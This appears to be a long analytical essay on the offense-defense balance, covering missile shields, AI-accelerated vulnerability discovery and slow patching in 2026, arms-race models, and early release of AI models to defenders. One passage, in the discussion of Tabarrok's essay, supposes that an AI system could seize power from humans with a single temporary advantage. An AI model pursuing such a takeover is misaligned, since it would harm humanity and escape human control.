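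Large nuclear powers may worry about even a limited enemy defense, because it could stop a much larger share of their missiles after a surprise attack. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and its enemy has a shield that can stop ten. The shield would make little difference if the country launched all 400. But if the enemy struck first and left the country with only 20, the shield could stop half of them. McNamara recognized this in 1966, when he wrote that Soviet planners would judge an American defense by what it could do after an American first strike.

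In May 2025 Russia and China jointly called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing." Russia already had weapons intended to get around missile defenses, and in October 2025 it announced tests of two of them, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. Neither follows the high path through space that ballistic missiles take. Russia had presented both in 2018 as part of its answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

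Russia and the United States can also add warheads cheaply. New START, which limited each of them to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired on February 5, 2026 without a replacement. Both have warheads in storage and missiles with room for more. The Minuteman III, for instance, now carries one warhead but has room for three. Putting a stored warhead on an existing missile costs far less than building a new missile, so the cost-exchange ratio for a large shield is even worse than the comparison with Sentinel suggests.

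China has fewer warheads but is building more. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 600 in 2024 and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. This buildup began before Golden Dome, since researchers found more than 200 new missile silos in satellite images of China in 2021. Chinese planners may have been responding to earlier American defenses or to more accurate American missiles that could destroy their small force, or they may have wanted equal status. Any of these motives would give them a reason to continue even if Congress canceled Golden Dome.

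## How is AI changing the contest between attackers and defenders of software?

AI makes it much easier for both attackers and defenders to find flaws in software. Under the ratio formula, an equal improvement on both sides would not change the balance. Software is different because a program has a limited number of flaws. Once defenders have found and fixed nearly all of them, attackers have little left to find, however hard they search.

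### More searching helps attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked how the balance changes as both sides invest more. One of their examples is the search for zero days, which are flaws that a program's developers and users don't know about. An attacker gains a zero day when it finds a flaw that the defender has missed, so on average

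zero days = flaws the attacker finds × share of all flaws the defender has missed

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds a share x of them, and the defender fixes all it finds. The attacker finds 100x flaws, of which 100x(1 − x) remain unfixed, or 9 when x is 0.1, 25 when x is 0.5, and 9 again when x is 0.9. While x is small, each side mostly finds flaws the other has missed, so an increase in x helps the attacker. As x approaches 1, the defender fixes so many flaws that the attacker rarely finds one it can use.

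The number of open flaws falls after the midpoint, but this may not make the program safe. If an attacker needs only one flaw, nine open flaws still leave the program exposed. The average number of open flaws falls below one only when both sides find about 99% of the flaws.

This means that m is not always a fixed property of the technology. If the defender has found 10 of the 100 flaws, an attacker has to find only about 1.1 to expect one zero day, so the defender's finds are 9 times the attacker's. If the defender has found 50, the attacker has to find 2, and the ratio rises to 25. If the defender has found 90, the attacker has to find 10, and the ratio falls back to 9. This ratio is close in meaning to m, and it changes with the amount of searching alone.

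Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in ground war, where attackers look for gaps in a defensive line. A wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it. In 1940 German forces went around the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. With twice the resources on both sides, France might have closed the gap.

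They doubted that missile defense would follow this pattern. If each interceptor stops a missile 80% of the time, two missiles get through when a ship fires ten interceptors at ten missiles, and 20 get through when it fires 100 at 100. The ship can't just fire many more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

### Finding flaws without fixing them

In the formula, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to check the report, write a fix and get users to install it. If the defender fixes only a share f of the flaws it finds, 100x(1 − fx) stay open.

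| Share of flaws each side finds | Open if the defender fixes all it finds | Open if it fixes half | Open if it fixes a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 | 45 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 | 74 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 80 |

The number of open flaws peaks when x, the share of flaws each side finds, equals 1/(2f), where f is the share of its finds that the defender fixes. If the defender fixes half of its finds or fewer, the number keeps rising as both sides get better at searching, which helps the attacker.

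The formula also assumes that the two sides search independently. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so defenders gain little by looking. His argument holds when both sides find few flaws, but AI tools may lead them to the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that such overlap helps the defender. For example, if each side finds 50 of 100 flaws and the defender has found 80% of the attacker's, 10 stay open to attack instead of 25. Overlap helps much less when repair is slow. If the defender fixes only a fifth of the flaws it finds, even complete overlap reduces the number of open flaws only from 45 to 40.

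Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has seen different finders report the same software flaw more often as models improve. A company that finds a flaw in someone else's software usually gives the developers time to fix it before publishing the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's own deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. The company reasoned that a flaw can no longer stay private for months. The shorter deadline protects users only if developers can meet it, and Anthropic will allow more time for flaws that are hard to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure.

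Finally, the formula assumes that nobody adds new flaws. Suppose developers add ten a month. If they find and fix 10% of the existing flaws each month, the backlog settles at 90 flaws. If they find and fix 90%, it settles at about one. Good tools can keep a changing program fairly safe, as long as developers fix flaws as quickly as the tools find them.

### Defenses that give attackers more to gain

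Defensive spending can make an attacker's spending more worthwhile. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) modeled attackers who use AI to strengthen their attacks and to wear down their target's AI defenses. The more defenses there are, the more the attacker gains by wearing them down. The "discount" is the effectiveness that defenses lose this way.

The model is a version of the ratio formula:

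chance of a breach = q₀h ÷ (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds))

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach when neither side uses AI, h is the factor by which AI multiplies the attacker's strength, and d is the amount of AI the defender has deployed. Each unit of d adds δs to the defender's strength, where s measures how much the defender can learn from its monitoring and δ falls as the attacker adds AI. Bono's "arms race ratio" R compares the effect of the attacker's next unit of AI with the effect of the defender's:

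R = h′(1 + δds) ÷ (hδs) + |δ′|d ÷ δ

h′ and |δ′| are the rates at which h rises and δ falls as the attacker adds AI. The part before the plus sign comes from stronger attacks, and the part after it comes from worn-down defenses, so the second part is zero if no defenses are worn down. When R is above 1, the attacker's next unit does more than the defender's. In the ordinary ratio formula, the same comparison gives the defender's arms divided by the attacker's, which equals m when the odds are even.

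For example, suppose a breach has a 50% chance without AI and each unit of defensive AI adds as much strength as the defender had at the start. The attacker has no AI yet, and its first small purchases raise its strength at a rate of 50% per unit and reduce defensive AI's effectiveness at the same rate. R is then 0.5 + d. The last two columns show how fast the attacker's first purchases raise the chance of a breach, in percentage points per unit.

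| Defender's AI (d) | Chance of a breach | R | Attacker's return if AI only strengthens attacks | Attacker's return if AI also wears down defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 33% | 1.5 | 11.1 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 25% | 2.5 | 9.4 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 17% | 4.5 | 6.9 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 10% | 8.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 |

If AI only strengthened attacks, every unit of defense would make the attacker's AI less useful. But if AI also weakens defenses, the first unit of defense raises the attacker's return on AI by a third. The return falls back to its level with no defense only when the defender has four units.

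The chance of a breach falls with each row of the table, so a high R is not a reason to stop defending. R rises partly because each unit of defense adds less protection than the one before, which would happen even if attackers could not wear defenses down. In Bono's model, the race settles at a single point under fairly broad conditions, but both sides end up spending heavily if attackers can wear defenses down quickly.

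Bono's main result is about defenders with many systems to protect, such as email, laptops and cloud storage. Suppose a company's security team divides its attention equally among ten systems. If the team never uses what it learns from one system to protect another, R starts ten times as high as it would for a single system. If everything it learns applies to all ten, R starts no higher than for one. If half does, R starts about 1.8 times as high. In the example, R would start at 5, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively, so sharing lessons across systems could decide whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage in the next purchase. These results are theoretical, and Bono did not estimate from data how quickly real attackers wear defenses down.

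### Organizations that attackers used to ignore

AI may change the contest in too many ways for a single formula to cover. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer networks and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike, while defenders design their own networks and can watch what happens on them. Lohn then considered how AI might affect each argument, along with 48 other claims about cyber conflict gathered by Jervis and two colleagues. Lohn listed 44 likely effects, some helping attackers and some helping defenders, but reached no overall answer. Estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of a million, so measuring the balance by cost would not settle the question either.

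Defenses only help organizations that use them, and Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that many don't. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had trained staff in security during the past year.

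Larger companies can fail too, as the credit agency Equifax did in 2017. In March, the makers of a program it used announced a serious flaw. Equifax patched most of its systems within days but missed one old application. In May, attackers got in through that application and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice. Years earlier, an audit had warned the company about its patching.

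Murphy and Stone think that many organizations have escaped attack so far because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. In the earlier example of three sites, the attacker likewise left the least valuable one alone even though it had no defenses. AI can take over much of the skilled work, which makes less valuable targets worth attacking. If an attempt costs $10,000 and succeeds one time in ten, it is profitable on average only if success brings in more than $100,000. If the cost falls to $100 with the same odds, attacking any target worth more than $1,000 becomes profitable.

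AI can also help defenders. Google used it to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and the developers fixed it before releasing the code. But Murphy and Stone expect such benefits to go mainly to companies with strong security teams. Other companies tend to raise their spending only after a successful attack. They may be slow to respond to a higher m because they don't know it has risen.

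### Flaws found, fixed and exploited in 2026

The number of known software flaws has risen quickly. Most are entered in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by November 13 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker counted 97,664 by the next day, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the new entries to AI.

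Much of the increase came in the fall. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of software flaws, lists 57,883 entries for the first eight months of the year, or about 7,000 a month. The totals in mid-November imply roughly 16,000 a month from September on. Trackers count somewhat differently, and more organizations can now add entries to the list, but neither seems enough to explain such a sudden rise.

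Cornelißen also reports VulnCheck's finding that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At a constant share, when the number of flaws doubles, so does the number exploited. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reported that the number of exploitations had grown by almost 100%.

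Attackers have not yet made much use of the flaws that AI finds for defenders. In July a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was helping people research flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). One reason may be that attackers don't need new flaws while old ones still work. In the first week of September 2026, sensors recorded attempts to use flaws that had been public since 2017, 2018 and 2019. The true share of AI-discovered flaws that attackers exploit may be higher than 1%, because exploitation can escape notice or come long after discovery.

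Anthropic's public records give the most detailed view of whether repair is keeping up. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 possible flaws by November 2. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94%, though *About this dashboard* explains that the 94% includes duplicates and flaws that developers chose not to fix.

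| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to open-source developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Developers had patched more than six times as many flaws by November as by May, but the backlog still tripled. The patched share of 12% is far below the half at which better searching starts to help defenders in the simple model. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the developers, because many of the reports were recent. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 of them without outside review, so some may not describe real flaws.

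VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher account, counting only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, when Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the two totals differ because 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while 629 includes every flaw that developers have patched since receiving a report. The larger number better indicates how many flaws remain open. But VulnCheck is right that reports take up developers' time. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as minor and had not yet assessed the other nine.

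AI now finds possible software flaws faster than people can check them. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had been able to check only about 6,000 of 29,000 possible flaws by hand. In the same post, it reported that language models found over 85% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, in 2026, up from under 20% at the start of 2025.

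If those percentages applied to both sides in the 100-flaw example, the number of open flaws would fall from 16 to 13 when defenders fixed everything they found, and rise from about 20 to 76 when they fixed 12% of it. Real figures would differ, because a test can include only flaws that someone already knows about, and attackers may not have the best models. But the example shows why the share of flaws that defenders fix may matter more than further improvements in finding them.

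Repair seems to go faster where one company controls the software. In October 2026, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, October 2026). Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). Such companies can pay engineers to check and repair what AI finds, while many open-source projects are maintained by volunteers. Microsoft's patches still protect only the customers who install them.

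### Giving up ground in software

A defender of software can concede ground by closing a service, giving up a feature or, probably most often, leaving a known flaw unfixed. If attackers use only one or two flaws in a hundred, a defender that can guess which ones can put off fixing most of the others. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends choosing what to patch by evidence of exploitation, exposure to attack and importance to the business, rather than by severity scores alone. But attackers may later start using a flaw that nobody uses now, so leaving it unfixed is safe only as long as the guess remains right.

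The developers of curl gave up some secrecy. Software projects usually discuss security reports in private until a fix is ready. According to Cornelißen, curl has accepted reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public since October 26, 2026, because its developers were receiving so many. Attackers can now read about these flaws as early as the developers can, but the developers can spend more of their time on serious ones. The rule was still in force in mid-November, and the volume of reports shows no sign of falling.

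On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released urgent fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported. News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation.

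Closing a site briefly makes sense when the danger is high now and will soon be much lower. Suppose a site loses $100,000 for each day it is closed and would lose $5 million in a break-in. It should close if the chance of a break-in that day is above 2%, and reopen once a patch brings the chance below that. The site concedes ground for a few days because it expects to be much easier to defend afterward. We can't tell whether the closures prevented any break-ins, since sites that stayed open may have patched in time.

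Older cases show that whether a withdrawn service returns depends on how much its owner needs it. In January 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies 48 hours to disconnect two Ivanti products that controlled access to their networks. Staff needed that access to do their jobs, and the agencies could reconnect the products after rebuilding and updating them. Google, by contrast, decided in 2018 to close the consumer version of its social network Google+ after finding a flaw that could have exposed data from up to 500,000 accounts. Few people used the network, and 90% of visits lasted less than five seconds. When Google found another flaw two months later, it brought the closing date forward by four months. Google could have fixed the software, but the service wasn't worth the continuing cost of protecting it.

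Cryptography is harder to repair than ordinary software. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the public was in no immediate danger. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

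Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency urged the country's most sensitive networks to speed up the same switch. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and involved algorithms in current use, though it too saw no immediate threat. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

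Moving to new algorithms will probably be a permanent retreat. A programmer can correct a coding mistake and keep the program, but an algorithm with a mathematical weakness may have to be replaced. Defenders were already planning to leave the older algorithms because of quantum computers, so the announcement mainly changed when they would leave. They also give up less than in most retreats because they have better algorithms to move to. But moving can't protect encrypted messages that someone has already copied and may be able to read later. And organizations that take months to install an ordinary patch may need years to replace their cryptography, so many of them will still depend on the old algorithms long after the most careful defenders have moved.

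## Is strengthening the defender always an improvement?

A stronger defender can leave two rival states worse off in total, according to the model by Bressler and colleagues. They argue that the states' combined welfare is highest when defense has a very large advantage, second highest when offense does, and lowest in between. A defensive technology that shifted the balance from a very large offensive advantage toward the middle would therefore lower their combined welfare.

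The table uses the earlier example, in which winning is worth 2.1 periods of income. It shows the combined total the two states can expect from now on, after subtracting arms spending and discounting later gains. If they trusted each other completely and bought no arms, the total would be 4.8.

| m | Outcome | Total for both states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Peace | 4.77 |
| 0.5 | Peace | 4.61 |
| 1 | Peace, just barely | 3.87 |
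| Just above 1 | War | 3.05 |
| 3 | War | 3.31 |
| 10 | War | 3.75 |
| 100 | War | 4.06 |

### Why the total falls and then rises

Bressler and colleagues give three causes. Two are the spending patterns described earlier. A higher m makes peace more expensive to keep, but once war is certain and m is above 1, a higher m reduces the arms each side buys. The third cause is that wars get shorter.

As before, a war is a series of operations, each with a 1 ÷ (m + 1) chance of a stalemate that leads to another. If an operation costs k, the states always pay for the first, pay for a second with probability 1 ÷ (m + 1), and pay for a third with that probability squared. The sum is

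expected war cost = k ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ (m + 1)) = k(m + 1) ÷ m

The last fraction is upside down in the March 2024 text, which would make the cost of war lowest where stalemates are most common. A later proof in the appendix uses the correct version.

If k is 0.05 per period, a war costs 0.1 at m = 1 and 0.055 at m = 10, so the total at m = 10 is 3.83 instead of 3.75. Shorter wars matter most for very patient states. These states spend everything they have on a war whatever m is, so their total rises only because wars are shorter.

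Long wars also make strong defense safer. At m = 0.1 the expected cost is 0.55, so even a certain victory would net only 0.45. Below m = 1/8, neither state would attack an unarmed neighbor, so neither needs arms.

### When a decisive war beats an armed peace

Bressler and colleagues also claim that a large jump in m can raise the total by replacing a costly peace with a quick war. The war ends both states' arms spending for good. In exchange, the winner pays for the war, and the part of the loser's income that a conqueror can't use disappears. If m is extremely high, war gives the larger total when

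both states' arms spending in peace > war cost + discount factor × (loser's income − its value to the conqueror)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35, so a jump in offensive advantage can raise the total only if each state is already spending more than 17.5% of its income on arms. At m = 1 each spends 23%, and a jump to an m above about 16 would raise the total. At m = 0.5 each spends only 5%, so no offensive advantage, however large, would raise it.

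The paper wrongly concludes from a numerical check, with a war cost of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, that war clearly does better than peace. With those numbers, war does better only if each state would otherwise spend more than 47.5% of its income on arms, but peace breaks down before spending passes about 27%. Once the states are at war, the total still rises with m, but it stays below the total under even the most expensive peace. Strong offense is therefore second best in only some contests.

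### What the total leaves out

A state that can only defend does worse as m rises. Its expected payoff in a war falls from 1.53 at m = 1 to 1.02 at m = 10, while the attacker's rises from 1.53 to 2.74. If the defender bought no arms and surrendered, it would get 1, so at m = 10 it gains only 0.02 by fighting.

The total also adds the winner's and loser's payoffs together. At m = 10, each state has 0.83 left after buying arms. The winner then gains 2.1 and the loser gets nothing more. The model includes no value for lives lost, and it includes the loser's future income only to the extent that the conqueror can use it.

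Bressler and colleagues assume identical states, and the U-shape can disappear without that assumption. Suppose winning is worth 1 to the attacker and 3 to the defender, and the defender never attacks. The total in a war falls from 3.75 at m = 1 to 2.75 at m = 9, then rises again but never above 3. As m rises, the attacker more often takes ground that the defender values more highly.

Governments also misjudge m. Bressler and colleagues list six invasions, from Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592 to Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980, that the attacker expected to win quickly but that turned into years of attrition. Suppose two states believe that m is 10 when it is really 0.1, and each operation costs 0.05. They buy arms for a short war and expect a total of 3.83. Instead they fight an average of 11 operations and end up with 2.84. If they had known the true value of m, they could have had 4.8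 without buying any arms.

### Japan and China

The main historical evidence for the benefits of easy conquest is the unification of Japan and of China. By the early sixteenth century, Japan had broken up into hundreds of small states. Their warlords relied on independent bands of warriors, rarely more than a few dozen men each, who fought for an agreed reward and then left. A warlord could win territory this way but seldom hold much of it.

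Later in the century Oda Nobunaga, Toyotomi Hideyoshi and Tokugawa Ieyasu built large permanent armies. Bressler and colleagues write that Hideyoshi combined siege cannon with encirclement to take castles quickly, usually with few casualties. Tokugawa won the decisive battle at Sekigahara in 1600, and Japan was mostly at peace until the 1860s.

China's Warring States period, from 475 to 221 BCE, ended in a similar way. Fortifications were almost impregnable at first, but attackers later had battering rams, catapults, rolling towers and permanent armies. These helped the state of Qin complete its nine-year conquest. Its ruler had an inscription carved on a sacred mountain announcing that people would never again need to take up arms.

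Both cases support the idea that easier conquest can end a long series of wars. But they fit the spending claim badly, because armies in the model shrink as offense gains a larger advantage, while armies in both countries grew enormously. Perhaps permanent armies mainly made numbers count for more, as a higher power n does in Fearon's arms race model, and the larger side won. Some of Hideyoshi's best-known sieges also owed little to cannon. He starved out the castle of Tottori in 1581 and flooded the land around Takamatsu in 1582.

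The benefits of unification depend on whom one counts and for how long. Hideyoshi invaded Korea two years after he unified Japan, and the invasion killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Qin's empire collapsed into civil war about 15 years after its final victory, and the prosperity that Bressler and colleagues credit to unification came under the next dynasty, the Han. Tokugawa rule lasted far longer, partly because the government kept its rivals weak. In 1615 it ordered most lords to tear down all but one of their castles.

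Bressler and colleagues don't recommend conquering the world, because oceans and mountains make most distant conquests difficult. They think unification helps most where attack is easy within a region but hard from outside, as on an island. They also caution that a bad regime is harder to remove once it rules everyone, and that rivalry between city-states may have helped ancient Greece and Renaissance Italy flourish.

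They also prefer federation to conquest. Alexander Hamilton and John Jay argued in the *Federalist Papers* that separate American states would keep fighting each other and have to pay for standing armies. A union by agreement saves that money without a war. In the example, the union would be worth 4.8 and a war at most 4.1.

### When half an improvement is worth having

Suppose a new technology reduces m from 10 to 3. Each side's war spending rises from 17% to 39% of its income, and the total falls from 3.75 to 3.31. Reducing m further to 0.5 brings peace, cuts spending to 5% per period and raises the total to 4.61. Someone who funds defensive research may not know in advance whether it will reduce m enough to bring peace.

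The first step may be worth taking if it makes the second more likely. Ignoring any delay, the expected total is higher than at m = 10 if the chance of going on to m = 0.5 is more than about one in three. Smaller reductions can also be enough if the cost of war is higher. When that cost is 0.3 instead of 0.1, peace can hold for m up to about 2.3, so reducing m from 10 to 2 would be enough.

The answer also depends on whether the attacker's gains should count. The total includes them, but few people would count a ransomware gang's income as a benefit. The defender's own payoff rises whenever m falls. It goes from 1.02 at m = 10 to 1.13 at m = 3, even though the defender spends more than twice as much. A partial improvement is therefore normally worth having against criminals.

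The exception is a contest that hurts bystanders. In the same example, the defender gains 0.11, while the two sides together spend 0.44 more on arms. If each extra dollar of arms does more than about 26 cents of damage to bystanders, strengthening the defender does more harm than good.

The benefit of strong offense also depends on a final victory, after which nobody needs arms. Computer security has no such victory, because a hospital still needs protection after a gang breaks into its network, including from other gangs. The case for strong offense as second best therefore doesn't apply to software.

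Better defense can help even if it stops no break-ins. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes a defender that can buy better discovery, faster response, or both. When attacks are very cheap, the defender does best by spending all the extra money on response. This reduces the expected time under compromise to 0.30, from 0.79 under a plan limited to discovery, and the defender's total cost to 4.10, from 6.57, in the model's units. When attacks cost twice as much, both plans leave a 58% chance of compromise, but faster response reduces the expected time under compromise from 0.58 to 0.25. Once attacks are expensive enough, the existing defenses deter them and the defender buys nothing more.

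### Defensive acceleration

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed deliberately speeding up technologies that favor defense, an idea that became known as defensive acceleration, or d/acc. His essay, "My techno-optimism," was a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, according to Fortune (2023). The idea led the startup incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a program for companies, 80,000 Hours reported.

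Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) aims to make defense easier without giving central authorities more power. He argues that free and decentralized societies do best when defense is easy, and he expects a period of war and then rule by the strongest when it is hard.

Bressler and colleagues, like Buterin, expect strong offense to end in rule by a single winner. They count the winner's savings on arms as a benefit, while Buterin worries about a ruler who poses as everyone's protector and stays in power permanently. The model has no term for lost freedom, so his objection doesn't affect its mathematics, but it is a good reason not to settle for strong offense as the second-best outcome.

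Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that new technology moves the balance much in either direction. The price of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Deaths in war per person show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013. He suggests this is because every attacker also has to defend. An invader must hold what it conquers, and a hacker needs good security.

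Defenders also adjust to new weapons. If cheap drones could sink $10 billion ships, the owner would buy protection rather than keep losing ships, as long as the protection cost less than the ships. A new weapon therefore can't harm a defender more than switching to the best alternative would. For some defenders, though, the best alternative is to withdraw, and others may lose before they can adjust. This argument also supports spending on defense, since someone has to develop and buy the protection.

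*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* points out that the balance is specific to a pair of opponents and that war deaths don't measure it, since long defensive wars can kill more people than quick conquests. Its main objection is that a temporary advantage may be enough to defeat an opponent for good. History has many examples of states that wiped out or absorbed others, and it didn't help the losers that the winners later had to defend themselves. An AI system trying to take power from humans would need only one such advantage. It might not have to defend against its own weapons, if they harmed only living things.

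The reply also notes that the deadliest wars have killed a growing share of humanity since 1600. A commenter suggested this may be because recent wars involved more of the world at once. A seventeenth-century civil war that killed 4.5% of Britain's people barely affected the global figure.

Tabarrok's evidence gives reason to doubt predictions of a permanent shift in the offense-defense balance. It is much weaker evidence against short shifts, because averages over centuries hide them. For AI policy, the timing of each side's gains may matter more than the final balance.

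Buterin faced a similar timing problem. The criticism he found most compelling was that very powerful AI might arrive within a few years, before anyone could build all these defenses. He proposed legal liability, possibly including the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, to give people time to prepare.

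### A head start for defenders

The companies that spend the most on computing power usually develop new AI capabilities first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain that these capabilities then spread as training gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Lower costs let more people reach a given level of performance, but they also let the leaders reach a higher one. The leaders therefore discover dangerous capabilities first and have some time to use them to build defenses.

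That lead can disappear if better performance stops being useful beyond some level, because others then catch up. In that case, Pilz and colleagues expect the outcome to depend on whether the capability itself favors attack or defense. Developers can also lose their lead if they publish a model's parameters, the numbers that make it work, or if someone steals them.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes how developers could use the lead through "differential access." They would promote low-risk cyber capabilities widely, give vetted defenders managed access to riskier ones, and restrict the most dangerous to a select few. But open tools also reach attackers, vetting is complicated and slows adoption, and tight restrictions leave most defenders without help. In one of the paper's schemes, the operator of a tightly controlled model would keep it in-house and use it to test other organizations'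 defenses.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) proposes a similar division. Developers would confine hacking agents to controlled environments and turn the flaws the agents find into patches and tests. Developers could then release agents that only defend.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct support for a head start. In its model, a defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backward from the patch once it is released.

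Suppose each of these steps except shipping has a 20% chance of success per round. On average, the attacker is ready after 10 rounds and the defender ships after 16. If a new model raises the chance to 50% for both, the attacker's average falls to 4 rounds and the defender's to 7, so the attacker still finishes first on average. If only the defender has the new model, the defender ships after an average of 7 rounds, while the attacker still needs 10. Landolt and colleagues found that early release to defenders did better than releasing to everyone at once or to no one. They cite Mozilla, which used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the model's public release.

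They used a panel of language models in place of experts to estimate how much each model speeds up each step, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. They also assume that attackers stay one generation behind during the head start.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues that withholding an AI model can delay defenders more than strong attackers. Spies and well-funded criminals may steal the model, copy it through its public service or use a foreign one, while small defenders often can't. In the paper's baseline case, strong attackers get a substitute after an average of 1.05 years and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years.

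A head start works only if the chosen defenders have their protection in place before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. Commey models all the waiting times as random with constant rates. If defenders deploy at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The table uses the 1.05-year average for attackers.

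| Defenders' average time to deploy | 3-month head start | 6-month head start | 1-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 57% | 74% | 80% |
| 1 year | 20% | 32% | 44% |

When defenders have a three-month head start, faster deployment helps more than a longer delay. For slow defenders, even an unlimited delay would work only about half the time, because attackers often get a substitute first. This is a serious problem for early access to AI that finds software flaws, because developers have patched few of those flaws so far.

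None of this proves that immediate release is better. Strong attackers might have found a substitute for a public model anyway, but releasing one also equips many weak attackers who would not have found one. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, and each was best under some assumptions. How often each was best depended heavily on the range of values used in the comparison.

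### Paying for those who can't

Early access does little for an organization that can't afford the model or has nobody to run it. Outdated security is common, as Murphy and Stone argued. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests financial incentives for companies that build AI tools to protect critical infrastructure. Defenders in critical sectors also struggle to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check their quality, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whereas attackers don't need to wait for such a standard.

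In the ratio formula, a subsidy that pays half of a defender's arms costs changes the odds as much as halving m. At m = 10, it raises the defender's chance of holding out from 9% to 17%, but it also raises the attacker's spending from 17% of income to 29%. A small subsidy may therefore produce a more expensive contest that the defender still usually loses. A larger subsidy, or one for defenders already close to deterring attacks, could do much more per dollar.

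The best argument for public money is that defenders often bear only part of the loss. If a break-in costs a hospital $1 million and its patients another $4 million, the hospital has reason to spend as if only $1 million were at stake. A subsidy can correct some of this underspending. Liability can too, because it makes the hospital pay for its patients' losses, but it may bankrupt an organization that has no money for security.

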